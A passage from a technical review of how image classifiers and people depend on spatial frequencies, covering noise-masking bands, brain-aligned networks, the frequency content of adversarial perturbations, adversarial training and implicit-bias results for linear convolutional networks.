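where x numbers the bands from 0 to 6. The curve's width at half its height is 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ octaves, and its centre lies at 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image. The height A gives the peak noise sensitivity.

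For the averaged human data, A is 4, μ is 4.5 and σ is 0.42. The human band is therefore centred at 39.6 cycles per image and is 1.00 octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles.

This width of 1.00 octave is less precise than it looks. Noise mattered in only two neighbouring bands, and the width is the distance between them. The fitted curve peaks between these two bands, is exactly half its peak height at each, and is practically zero at the other five tested bands. A taller, narrower curve would fit those two points equally well. Curves fitted to each person separately had an average width of 1.43 octaves.

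The networks' bands were much wider. The paper gives a range from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 1. Its appendix disagrees about both ends: the parameters listed for ViT-B imply 3.5 octaves, and that ResNet-50 appears among the networks that were too inaccurate on low-contrast images to test. These widths follow from the appendix's parameters:

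| Observer | Band width in octaves |
|---|---|
| People, averaged | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2, a scaled-up convolutional network | 2.3 |
| ViT-L | 3.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 |
| ViT-S | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (l2 budget 0.25) | 6.4 |

Every network in the table has a band more than twice as wide as the human one. The widths for convolutional networks and transformers overlap completely, so attention does not seem to determine the width.

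Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, compared people and networks without using a classification task. They gave 45 image encoders a plain grey image and the same image with a faint striped patch, and measured the angle between the two outputs. If an encoder had human-like sensitivity, all patches that people can barely see would produce the same small angle, whatever their frequency. None of the encoders showed this pattern, although DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, came closest overall. The encoders matched people better on how strongly one pattern hides another.

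### Would a narrower band make networks more robust?

Subramanian and colleagues found that the band's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51% of the variance in shape bias, the tendency to classify images by shape when shape and texture conflict. Width alone explained 29%. Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias, and people, who have the narrowest band, have the most. They suggest that narrowing a network's band might therefore make it more robust.

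In the study's series of adversarially trained ResNet-50s, however, the more robust networks had wider bands. These networks differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, and the three properties explained 66% of the variance in their robust accuracy. This series is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the study, because the networks without adversarial training differ in architecture, size and data, any of which could affect both band width and robustness.

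The 66% is weak evidence because the full series has ten networks, or seven without the three that the appendix lists as untestable. Three properties unrelated to robustness would, on average, explain a third of the variance among ten networks by chance, and half among seven.

The attack is also a problem because it allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel value, over six times the usual 4/255. Such a perturbation can have an l2 norm of 39, while the strongest training in the series used an l2 budget of 5, so a good attack should have brought every network's accuracy close to zero. At 4/255, the correlation between width and robustness disappeared. Subramanian and colleagues say this attack was too weak to separate the networks. But Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, separated the same networks with an eighth of that budget (0.5/255), finding accuracies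 from 19% to 64%.

Part of the widening could come from the 50% threshold. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on low-contrast images, and the masking test uses only such images. Suppose one network classifies 90% of them correctly without noise and another 55%. Noise that lowers both networks' accuracy by ten points pushes only the second below 50%, so the second seems sensitive to more frequencies.

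Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the low-contrast images without noise. They tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, using all 1,000 classes and all 50,000 validation images for every noise condition. Without the correction, the fit gave more than half of these networks a meaningless width of 11,295 octaves. With it, widths ran from 3.7 to 10.5, and the ordinary ResNet-50 had 5.7. All but the weakest adversarial training still widened the band, to at least 7.4 octaves, so the threshold is not the whole explanation. (Seven octave-wide noise bands cover only seven octaves, so the largest widths are extrapolations.)

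Changing only the training therefore changed the band's width at least as much as the width varied between ordinary architectures in the table. Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images, while those with wider bands tended to be more accurate under adversarial attack. There were many outliers, and they concluded that the band explains robustness poorly. If the relation is causal at all, narrowing the band might improve robustness to corruptions but reduce robustness to adversarial perturbations.

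Reliance on low frequencies is the main rival explanation for adversarial robustness. The two correlated across the 48 networks, but relying on low frequencies isn't sufficient for robustness. The network that kept the largest share of its accuracy on low-pass filtered images (84%) was trained with two strong augmentations and scored 40% under attack. An adversarially trained network that kept only 74% of its accuracy on those images scored 66% under attack.

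### Networks trained to match brain activity

Another way to test what makes human vision robust is to train a network to imitate the brain and see what changes. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, using brain scans of a person who had viewed 9,841 photographs. They used seven regions along the visual pathway, from V1, where the cortex first processes an image, to TO, a late region.

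The person had not seen the ImageNet images needed for training. For each region, they therefore first trained a ResNet-18 to predict the recorded activity from a photograph. A second ResNet-18 then learned to classify ImageNet images from 50 classes and to reproduce the predicted activity at the same time, with the loss

classification loss + α · ‖h(x) − g(x)‖².

Here g(x) is the predicted brain activity for image x, h(x) is the output of an extra layer on top of the network's features, and α sets the weight of the second task.

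All seven brain-aligned networks withstood PGD attacks better than the controls. Robustness generally rose along the visual pathway and was highest for TO, and the order was the same under AutoAttack. One control had no brain targets, another used targets from an untrained predictor, and two used the predicted activity for the wrong images. None of the controls gained much, so the benefit depends on information about the image, not just on the extra task. The order of the regions is less certain, because TO also had the cleanest recordings.

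This kind of gain may not require brain recordings. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced them with similarities computed from the images' pixels. The resulting networks were also more robust than ordinary ones and relied more on low frequencies.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change in frequency reliance explains the robustness gain. They computed PGD perturbations of size 4/255 for the brain-aligned networks and three of the controls, kept those that changed a correct answer, and measured the share of their energy in each spatial-frequency octave. They then compared each network's shares with those of the ordinary ResNet-18.

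An increase in the share between 28 and 56 cycles, the human band, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. With ten networks, the two rankings differ only by two swaps of neighbours. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles, −0.67 for 7 to 14 cycles, and −0.81 for 56 to 112. Increases in either the human band or the lowest frequencies could therefore have caused the gain.

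### Two meanings of reliance

The masking test measures how much random noise a network can tolerate in each frequency band, while the spectrum of an attack shows only how the attack's energy is divided among the bands.

If a network became half as sensitive to every frequency, it would withstand twice as much masking noise in each band, but its attack spectrum would not change. The shares also add up to 100%, so a rise in one band may only reflect a fall in another. The guided networks' larger share in the human band could partly result from their smaller share above 56 cycles.

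A network can put more of its sensitivity in the human band, between 28 and 56 cycles, and still fail when masking noise covers other frequencies. A large share in the human band therefore doesn't mean that the network's own band is as narrow as a human's. Researchers also can't compute an attack spectrum for people, because that would require the gradient of a person's responses.

Neither test directly measures how much information a network takes from a band. Suppose a score is a + 10b, where a is the size of a low-frequency pattern, typically 100, and b is the size of a high-frequency pattern, typically 1. The low-frequency pattern contributes 100 to the score and the high-frequency pattern 10. An l2 attack would put about 99% of its energy into b, and masking noise of equal size in each band would do ten times more damage in the high-frequency band. But removing the low-frequency band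 from the image would change the score more than removing the high-frequency band. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering and masking give different results in people too.

### Training networks towards the human band

Shao and colleagues then tested the two candidate bands by changing the training images. They used phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of every wave in an image but moves the waves outside a chosen band to random positions. If φ is the original phase of a wave and φᵣ a random one, the new phase is the angle of

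M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ).

The mask M is 1 at frequencies where phase is kept and 0 where it is randomized, with a gradual transition between them. A network trained on these images finds useful structure in the chosen band and misleading structure at other frequencies. Filtering only removes those other frequencies, so a network can still learn to use them from the unaltered training images. In experiments, filtering shifted the attack spectra less cleanly than randomizing phase and did not improve robustness.

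They trained ResNet-18s from scratch with 30% or 50% of the images scrambled, five times for each setting, and tested them on unscrambled photographs with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The masks preserved one of four ranges:

- the human band;
- frequencies below 3.5 cycles;
- the frequencies that survive a fixed blur, which include part of the human band;
- the frequencies that survive a blur of varying strength, which also include part of it.

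(As printed, the formula for the human-band mask would centre it at 22.6 cycles because it lacks the factor of 1.75. The attack spectra rose in the intended band, so this is probably only a slip in notation.)

Training towards the human band made the networks less robust than ordinary training did, and scrambling more of the images reduced robustness further. The effects of the three low-frequency settings ranged from no change to a small improvement. If the human band caused the brain-aligned networks' robustness, the networks trained towards it should have been the most robust.

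Training with the mask for frequencies below 3.5 cycles did not harm the network, even though this mask leaves far fewer waves in place than the human-band mask. Training on strange, scrambled images therefore does not seem to be harmful in itself.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether the two bands have to work together. Networks trained on both kinds of scrambled image had larger attack shares in both bands, as the brain-aligned networks do, but were still less robust than ordinary ones. The team then reversed the masks to scramble only the human band or only the lowest frequencies. Robustness fell in both cases, and fell more with the lowest frequencies scrambled, so the human band may contribute something but isn't uniquely necessary.

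A bias toward low frequencies can explain part of the robustness gained from brain alignment, but reproducing that part takes a much larger shift in the attack spectrum. In a comparison with matched training, two low-frequency settings shifted the spectrum about two and four times as much as brain alignment did. The network with the smaller shift was no more robust than any of the brain-aligned networks, while the one with the larger shift matched the network aligned to LO, a brain region in the middle of the robustness ranking.

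Shao and colleagues measured the distances between responses to every pair of 1,000 photographs, in each network and in the brain scans. Frequency training barely made the networks' pattern of distances more like the brain's. Shao and colleagues suggest that brain alignment changes how a network arranges images relative to one another, and that the shift in frequencies is a side effect. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly in this study.

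The experiment used one small convolutional network and 50 classes, and the training affected the whole network at once, whereas neurons in the visual cortex each prefer different frequencies. The training also shifted the network's emphasis towards the human band, but may not have narrowed the band that masking noise would reveal. The experiment therefore rules out a simple explanation of why brain alignment works, but tests the narrow-band idea of Subramanian and colleagues only indirectly.

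How a network comes to rely on low frequencies can also affect its robustness. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) produced this reliance with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. The network became more robust to low resolution but lost accuracy faster under Gaussian noise. In contrast, Yin and colleagues found that training with noise made networks more robust to noise, although they thought it also made them rely on low frequencies.

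### Blurring the input

Changing the frequencies in test images can make a network behave more like people without retraining. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (February 2026) blurred images before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large CLIP model. The images came from a benchmark of corrupted, stylized and otherwise altered photographs that people had seen for 200 milliseconds each.

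| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| ViT-H-14, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| ViT-H-14, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than chance would predict:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

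Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Blurring also raised this score for most of the other networks, especially OpenCLIP models with 14-pixel rather than 32-pixel patches.

The blurred network behaves more like people but is not more robust. Its accuracy on the altered images fell by six points, to the human level, and this fall itself helps to raise the error consistency score (κ). If the benchmark is treated as a single pool of images, which is a rough approximation, chance agreement with people falls from 62% to 60% while actual agreement rises from 73% to 75%, so about half of the gain in κ comes from the lower chance agreement. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, in that a network that classified every image correctly would have an error consistency of zero.

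The best blur also removes most of the human band found by masking. Its standard deviation is 2.5 pixels, so on a 224-pixel image it leaves about 15% of a wave's amplitude at 28 cycles per image, 2% at 40, and less than 0.1% at 56. Shrinking the image to 64 pixels removes everything above 32 cycles in each direction. Wolff and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the proposal to narrow networks' bands, but the frequencies left after their blur are mostly below the human band.

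Viewing time may explain the difference. Wolff and colleagues show that their blur roughly matches human contrast sensitivity for images shown for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for people to see fine detail well. In the masking experiment, people could look as long as they liked. The band people use may therefore depend on viewing conditions, which would make a single human band a poor target for training.

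Wolff and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. A blur would weaken high-frequency perturbations computed without the blur, but an attacker who knows about it can include it when computing the gradient and perturb the frequencies it lets through.

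## Which frequencies of an adversarial perturbation do the harm

An adversarial perturbation usually mixes many frequencies, and the strongest ones may not be the ones that fool the network. Some of the energy can be a by-product of the attack method. For example, the one-step l∞ attack keeps only the sign of each gradient value. This turns a sine wave into a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher multiples of the original frequency, whether or not the network responds to them. To find the harmful frequencies, researchers have to remove some frequencies and check whether the network recovers.

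### Filtering and swapping frequencies

Chen and colleagues attacked test images with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and gradually raised the cutoff. On CIFAR-10, they tested four convolutional networks: ResNet-18, a WideResNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the adversarial images peaked at about 40% and then fell to 0%, while accuracy on clean images filtered the same way kept rising to its normal level. At the lowest cutoffs, accuracy was nearly the same on clean and adversarial images, so they concluded that middle and high frequencies do the harm in convolutional networks.

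By contrast, three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies, and the gap then widened quickly. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns with three other attacks, including AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 64-pixel version of ImageNet.

The peak of 40% is low partly because the filter also blurs the picture. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of blur alone in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways and tested it on clean images filtered to keep only a central square of k × k frequencies. At k = 16 the filter keeps waves up to about 8 cycles per image in each direction, and at k = 32 it removes nothing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with accuracy under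 a 20-step PGD attack in the last column.

| Training | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 16 | k = 20 | k = 32 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.9 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| On images filtered at k = 16 | 45.3 | 84.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial | 57.8 | 73.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.0 | 51.7 |

At k = 16, the standard network gets more than half of the clean images wrong. The network trained on filtered images gets 91.5% right, so the blurred images still contain enough information to classify most of them. The standard network fails because it was not trained on images this blurred.

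This makes Chen and colleagues' comparison at low frequencies harder to interpret. At k = 8 the standard ResNet-18 recognizes only 17.9% of clean images, so no attack can lower its accuracy by more than 18 points. A network that tolerates blur better can show a larger gap between clean and attacked accuracy. Transformers lose less accuracy under low-pass filters, at least on ImageNet, and this alone could make their gap appear earlier.

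A second test by Chen and colleagues avoids the blur. They combined the low frequencies of the adversarial image with the high frequencies of the clean original, and also the reverse. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the first combination equals

x + L(δ),

where x is the clean image, δ the perturbation and L the low-pass filter. The picture stays complete, and only the perturbation loses frequencies. As they let in more of the perturbation, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 fell gradually from its clean level to zero, with most of the damage at middle and high frequencies. This is good evidence for ResNet-18, but they did not run the test on a transformer.

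### The effect of enlarging the images

Image resizing could also explain the transformer result. ViT-B/16 would cut a 32×32-pixel image into only four patches, so researchers commonly enlarge CIFAR images to 224×224 pixels for such networks. Chen and colleagues do not state which resolution their transformers used.

Enlarging an image adds no detail. A 32-pixel image can hold at most 16 cycles in each direction, and a 224-pixel image can hold 112, so after enlargement from 32 to 224 pixels, nearly all of the original content lies in the lowest seventh of the frequency range in each direction.

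Chen and colleagues express the cutoff as a fraction of the full frequency range. In a 32-pixel image, a cutoff of 0.1 passes frequencies up to 1.6 cycles per image, which leaves little more than a few blobs of colour. In a 224-pixel image, it passes frequencies up to 11.2 cycles, or 70% of the original image's range. If they enlarged the images for the transformers, even a low cutoff would have passed most of the original picture, along with any part of the attack at those frequencies. A gap between the two architectures could then appear at low cutoffs even if both were vulnerable to exactly the same frequencies. Giving cutoffs in cycles per image, or enlarging the images for the convolutional networks too, would show whether the enlargement explains the gap.

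Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by training ViTs with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels, which suit small images. The ViTs reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the researchers compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. PGD perturbations for each of the three ViTs had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet.

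Smaller patches also led to higher-frequency perturbations. A ViT's first layer applies the same weights to every patch, much as a convolution does. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. Architecture therefore affects the spectrum of the perturbations, even at similar accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for each of the ordinary ViTs.

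### Amplitude, phase and pixel attacks

Photographs of normal size also avoid the problem of enlargement. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, used images from an adversarial-attack competition and attacked pretrained ImageNet networks in three ways. One attack changed pixel values, one rescaled the amplitudes of the image's waves, and one shifted their phases. They compared the attacks at equal distortion, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

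PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error),

for pixel values between 0 and 1. A PSNR of 40 decibels means a typical error of 1% of the brightness range, and 50 decibels means about 0.3%.

| Network | Most effective attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixel |
| ResNet-152 | Pixel |
| ViT-B | Phase |
| ViT-L | Phase |
| Swin-B | Phase |
| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | Pixel |
| DeiT-S, without a teacher | Phase |

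When the attacks were strong enough to make the models misclassify most images, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to amplitude and phase attacks. Under weaker attacks (above 45 to 50 decibels), all the transformers were more robust than the ResNets to pixel attacks, and the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to amplitude and phase attacks.

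The two DeiT-S rows show that training can change which attack works best. The other transformers had also trained on far more images than the ResNets, but the paper's 2022 version reports similar trends for networks pretrained only on ImageNet.

These results depend on how well each search worked. A pixel attack can make any change to an image that a phase attack can, so a perfect pixel attack would never be weaker at the same distortion. The phase attack's success on ViTs therefore means that the pixel search missed better perturbations and made these networks look more robust than they were. Similarly, on ResNet-50, a phase attack restricted to high frequencies worked better than an unrestricted one, which could have made the same changes.

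Kim, Kim and Lee also examined the frequencies of the distortion that the phase attack caused. It was mostly at high frequencies for ResNet-50, and mostly at low frequencies for ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S. Part of this low-frequency distortion comes from the attack itself. Shifting the phase of a wave with amplitude M by an angle Δ changes its Fourier entry by

|M · e^(i(φ+Δ)) − M · e^(iφ)| = 2M · |sin(Δ/2)|.

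Photographs have their largest amplitudes at low frequencies, so equal phase shifts change those frequencies most. The ResNet-50 result is stronger evidence than the transformer results, because the search on ResNet-50 went against this tendency. The best evidence for the transformers comes from attacks on ViT-B that could shift phases in only one band. The attack limited to high frequencies was less effective than the low-frequency and unrestricted attacks.

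To test how much the networks depend on phase, Kim, Kim and Lee combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, for all possible pairs, and recorded the predicted class:

| Network | Class of the phase image | Class of the amplitude image | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 0.11% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B | 33.92% | 0.26% | 65.82% |

They concluded that transformers rely on phase more than convolutional networks do. But when ResNet-50 chose one of the two source classes, it chose the phase image's class 95% of the time, compared with 99% for ViT-B. The main difference is that ResNet-50 rarely recognized anything in the mixed images. ViT-B could have recognized more because of its architecture or because it was pretrained on about ten times as many images.

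Another of their tests is weaker evidence. ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy when they reduced all amplitudes by 90%, while reducing the phases did more harm. But reducing every amplitude by the same factor only darkens the image to a tenth of its brightness, whereas reducing the phases moves the waves relative to one another, which scrambles the picture. A fair comparison would also change the amplitudes relative to one another.

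### Dataset, training and architecture

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the dataset determines which frequencies an attack uses. They measured how strongly a ResNet-18's output responds to each frequency in a perturbation. With standard training, the network responded most to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but to low and middle frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed the same pattern.

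Training networks on images with 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter removed lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The networks evidently need low frequencies much more on the larger images.

Image size could explain this difference too, since 16 cycles per image is the top of the range for CIFAR-10 but near the bottom for ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues checked this by training on shrunken versions of ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, and the difference from CIFAR-10 remained. The dataset therefore seems to have an effect apart from image size.

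This doesn't rule out an effect of architecture, because both of their networks are convolutional. The ViT experiment of Ortega Caro and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and still found a difference. They also compared several simpler architectures, whose perturbation spectra differed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency detail. An architecture's preference for certain frequencies seems to matter only if the data contain something useful there. (Part of their explanation is a proof for linear networks, the subject of the next section.)

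Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training also matters. They computed PGD perturbations for the three kinds of ResNet-18 in the table above. Perturbations for the network trained on filtered images were concentrated in the band the filter kept, while those for the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. They conclude that both the dataset and the model shape the spectrum, though their models differ only in training.

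They then filtered the perturbations before adding them to clean images, which works like the swap test. For standard networks, the high frequencies did more harm on CIFAR-10, while the low frequencies did more harm on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The two CIFAR datasets have the same image size and similar photographs, so resolution can't explain why their results differ. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, which may require different features.

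Huang and colleagues explain these results by saying that attacks find the frequencies a network is sensitive to. That is nearly true by definition, because attacks follow the network's gradient. A more informative question is whether attacks use the same frequencies the network needs to classify clean images correctly.

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, tested this by learning two masks for each image. One mask keeps as few frequencies as possible while the network still classifies the clean image correctly. The other keeps as few as possible while the network still gives the same wrong answer for the attacked image. They compared the two masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks that differ only by a constant factor and 0 for masks with no frequency in common. The second measure in the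 table also detects nonlinear relations. The ranges cover three attacks.

| Network and dataset | Average cosine similarity | Nonlinear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.60–0.66 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.59–0.60 | 0.62–0.63 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | 0.53–0.56 | 0.56–0.59 |

The cosine similarities are hard to judge without a baseline, because two unrelated masks would also score above zero if both mostly kept low frequencies. The nonlinear correlations are better evidence, since each had a p-value of 0.01 in a permutation test. The link holds for both architectures and is only slightly weaker for the transformer.

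But the overlap can't be complete. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022), Karantzas, Besier and colleagues learned similar masks from clean images and applied them to the attacked versions. This restored the network's original accuracy, so the masks must have removed much of what made the attack work. They may also have pushed the network towards the correct answer, because each mask was tuned to preserve the network's response to one clean image.

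### How adversarial training moves perturbations to lower frequencies

Adversarial training shifts the harmful frequencies downwards. When Chen and colleagues repeated the swap test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the low and middle frequencies were the harmful ones. In the filtering test, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on attacked images rose to its final level without the sudden drop seen in standard networks. Karantzas and colleagues found a similar shift in the frequencies that a small VGG network trained on five ImageNet classes needed. The shift was stronger for waves running in some directions than in others.

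Adversarial training can shift a network's vulnerability toward lower frequencies, but the size of the shift depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against standard networks and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. This reversal did not occur on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, where adversarial training raised accuracy under attack across the whole frequency range. The standard networks on those datasets already depended on lower frequencies, which left less room for a shift.

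A simple model suggests why the shift occurs. Suppose a low-frequency pattern has strength +10 in one class and −10 in the other, while a high-frequency pattern has strength +1 or −1. An attacker who can change either pattern by up to 2 can reverse the high-frequency one but can only weaken the low-frequency one from 10 to 8. A network trained on attacked images therefore learns to ignore the high-frequency pattern, and later attacks have to change the low-frequency one. Photographs have less energy at high frequencies, so patterns there are generally easier to overwrite.

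Gavrikov and Keuper showed with 48 ResNet-50s that relying on low frequencies is not enough for robustness. The ResNet-18 trained on filtered images is an extreme case, with an accuracy of 0.1% under PGD. In a less extreme case, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Perturbations for this classifier, like those for adversarially trained networks, had little high-frequency energy. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but needed adversarial training to be competitive at larger perturbations.

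Maiya and colleagues also varied how much weight the training attack gave to low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies generally made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, however, robustness fell sharply when low frequencies received 90% of the weight, probably because middle frequencies received too little. On CIFAR-10, robustness also rose at first and then fell steeply, because high-frequency attacks remain dangerous there. Adversarial training therefore has to cover all the frequencies that matter for the dataset, even though it leaves the network most vulnerable at the lower ones.

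### Resisting noise but failing under attack

In the band-noise tests, ViTs resisted high-frequency random noise better than ResNets did. This is compatible with ViTs' failure under low-frequency attacks. In a linear model with n input dimensions, the worst perturbation of a given length moves the score √n times as far as a typical random one. The same holds within a single frequency band if n counts only the independent directions in that band. For a 224-pixel colour image, n is about 600 below 8 cycles and about 88,700 between 56 and 112 cycles.

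Consider two imaginary linear networks. The "low" network has a weight length of 10 in the low band and 1 in the high band, and the "high" network has the reverse. The table shows how far each perturbation moves the score:

| Perturbation | "Low" network | "High" network |
|---|---|---|
| Random high-frequency noise, length 50 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| High-frequency attack, length 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Low-frequency attack, length 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

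The noise typically changes each pixel value by 13% of the brightness range. The attacks are a hundred times smaller, typically changing each value by a third of one colour step. The "low" network is ten times less sensitive to the noise, but an attacker who can choose the frequency band can move both scores equally far.

The ViTs of Ortega Caro and colleagues resemble the "low" network. The attack fooled both the ViTs and the ResNet on nearly every image, so this test can't show which is more robust to weaker attacks. At the faintest distortions Kim, Kim and Lee tested, pixel attacks fooled the ResNets more often than the transformers, while phase and amplitude attacks fooled ResNets, ViTs and DeiT-S about equally often.

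## Linear networks, where architecture provably sets the weakness

The weights of the "low" and "high" networks above were invented for the example. For linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers, one can prove which weights training will produce, and therefore which perturbations do the most harm. Such a network computes a single weighted sum β·x of the pixel values x, however many layers it has, and the sign of this score gives the class.

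*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of building β. In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every input. The convolutional network slides filters as wide as the image across it, wrapping around at the edges, and ends in one fully connected layer. Both networks can produce any β, so they can express the same classifiers.

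If some β classifies every training image correctly, the data are linearly separable, and infinitely many others do so too. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent picks different ones for the two networks. Among all β with y(β·x) ≥ 1 for every training image x with label y = ±1,

- a fully connected network of any depth converges to the direction of the β with the smallest l2 norm, ‖β‖₂;
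- a two-layer convolutional network converges to the direction of the β whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest l1 norm, ‖β̂‖₁ = |β̂₁| + |β̂₂| + ….

A small l1 norm favours solutions in which most entries are exactly zero, so the convolutional network tends to use few image frequencies.

### From small weights to few frequencies

The first of the proof's two parts concerns the direction in which the weights grow during training. The training loss for one image is exp(−y β·x), which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Once the weights are large, most of the loss comes from the images with the lowest scores for their correct class. Training therefore tends towards the direction that makes the lowest score as high as possible for a given sum of squared weights. This is also the direction of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every image a score of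 at least 1.

The second part translates this sum into a property of β. The Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so each coefficient of β is a product of one coefficient from the filter and one from the final layer:

β̂ = û · v̂.

Two factors whose product has size |β̂| have the smallest sum of squares, 2|β̂|, when each has size √|β̂|. Adding this minimum over all frequencies gives 2‖β̂‖₁. For two fully connected layers, the smallest sum of squared weights is 2‖β‖₂, which depends only on the length of β and not on its frequencies.

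The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge.

### Images with two pixels

An image with pixels p and q has two Fourier coordinates, (p + q)/√2 for overall brightness and (p − q)/√2 for contrast. Suppose every image of one class has coordinates (3, 1) and every image of the other has (−3, −1). A classifier with Fourier weights (a, b) then needs 3a + b ≥ 1.

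The shortest such vector is (0.3, 0.1), the fully connected solution, and its l1 norm is 0.4. The smallest possible l1 norm is 1/3, at (1/3, 0), so the convolutional network gives contrast zero weight.

One can watch this happen during training. If gradient descent adjusts a and b directly, it raises them in the ratio 3 to 1 and keeps both. In the convolutional network, let both layers start with the same small positive weights, u for brightness and v for contrast, so that β̂ = (u², v²). The gradient for a weight in one layer contains the matching weight in the other, which gives

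u′ = 3su and v′ = sv,

where s shrinks as the loss falls. Each weight grows in proportion to its own size, and u grows in proportion to v³. The share of contrast in β̂ therefore shrinks towards zero.

The outcome can be worse with more layers. Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training a network of depth L approaches a stationary point of ‖β̂‖ with exponent 2/L, which need not be the minimum. In a three-layer network that starts the same way, u′ = 3su² and v′ = sv², so 1/u − 3/v stays constant. If v starts more than three times as large as u, v therefore grows without limit while u stays bounded. The network converges to (0, 1), which ignores brightness, the stronger of the two signals.

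### Each solution is the most robust against one attack

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, connected these solutions to adversarial robustness through a known result from robust optimization. An attacker with budget ε in some norm can lower a linear score by at most ε‖β‖∗, where

‖β‖∗ = the largest value of β·δ over all perturbations δ of norm 1

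is called the dual norm. An image with score 1 therefore withstands every perturbation smaller than 1/‖β‖∗, and the most robust classifier is the one with the smallest dual norm. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the l∞ norm is the l1 norm, which is why the l1 norm of the weights appeared in the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The fully connected solution is thus the most robust one possible against perturbations of limited length. The two-layer convolutional solution is the most robust against perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is limited. These are the distances to failure for the two-pixel images, with the best value that any linear classifier could reach:

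| Limit on the perturbation | Fully connected | Convolutional | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (l2) | 3.16 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| Largest Fourier coefficient | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
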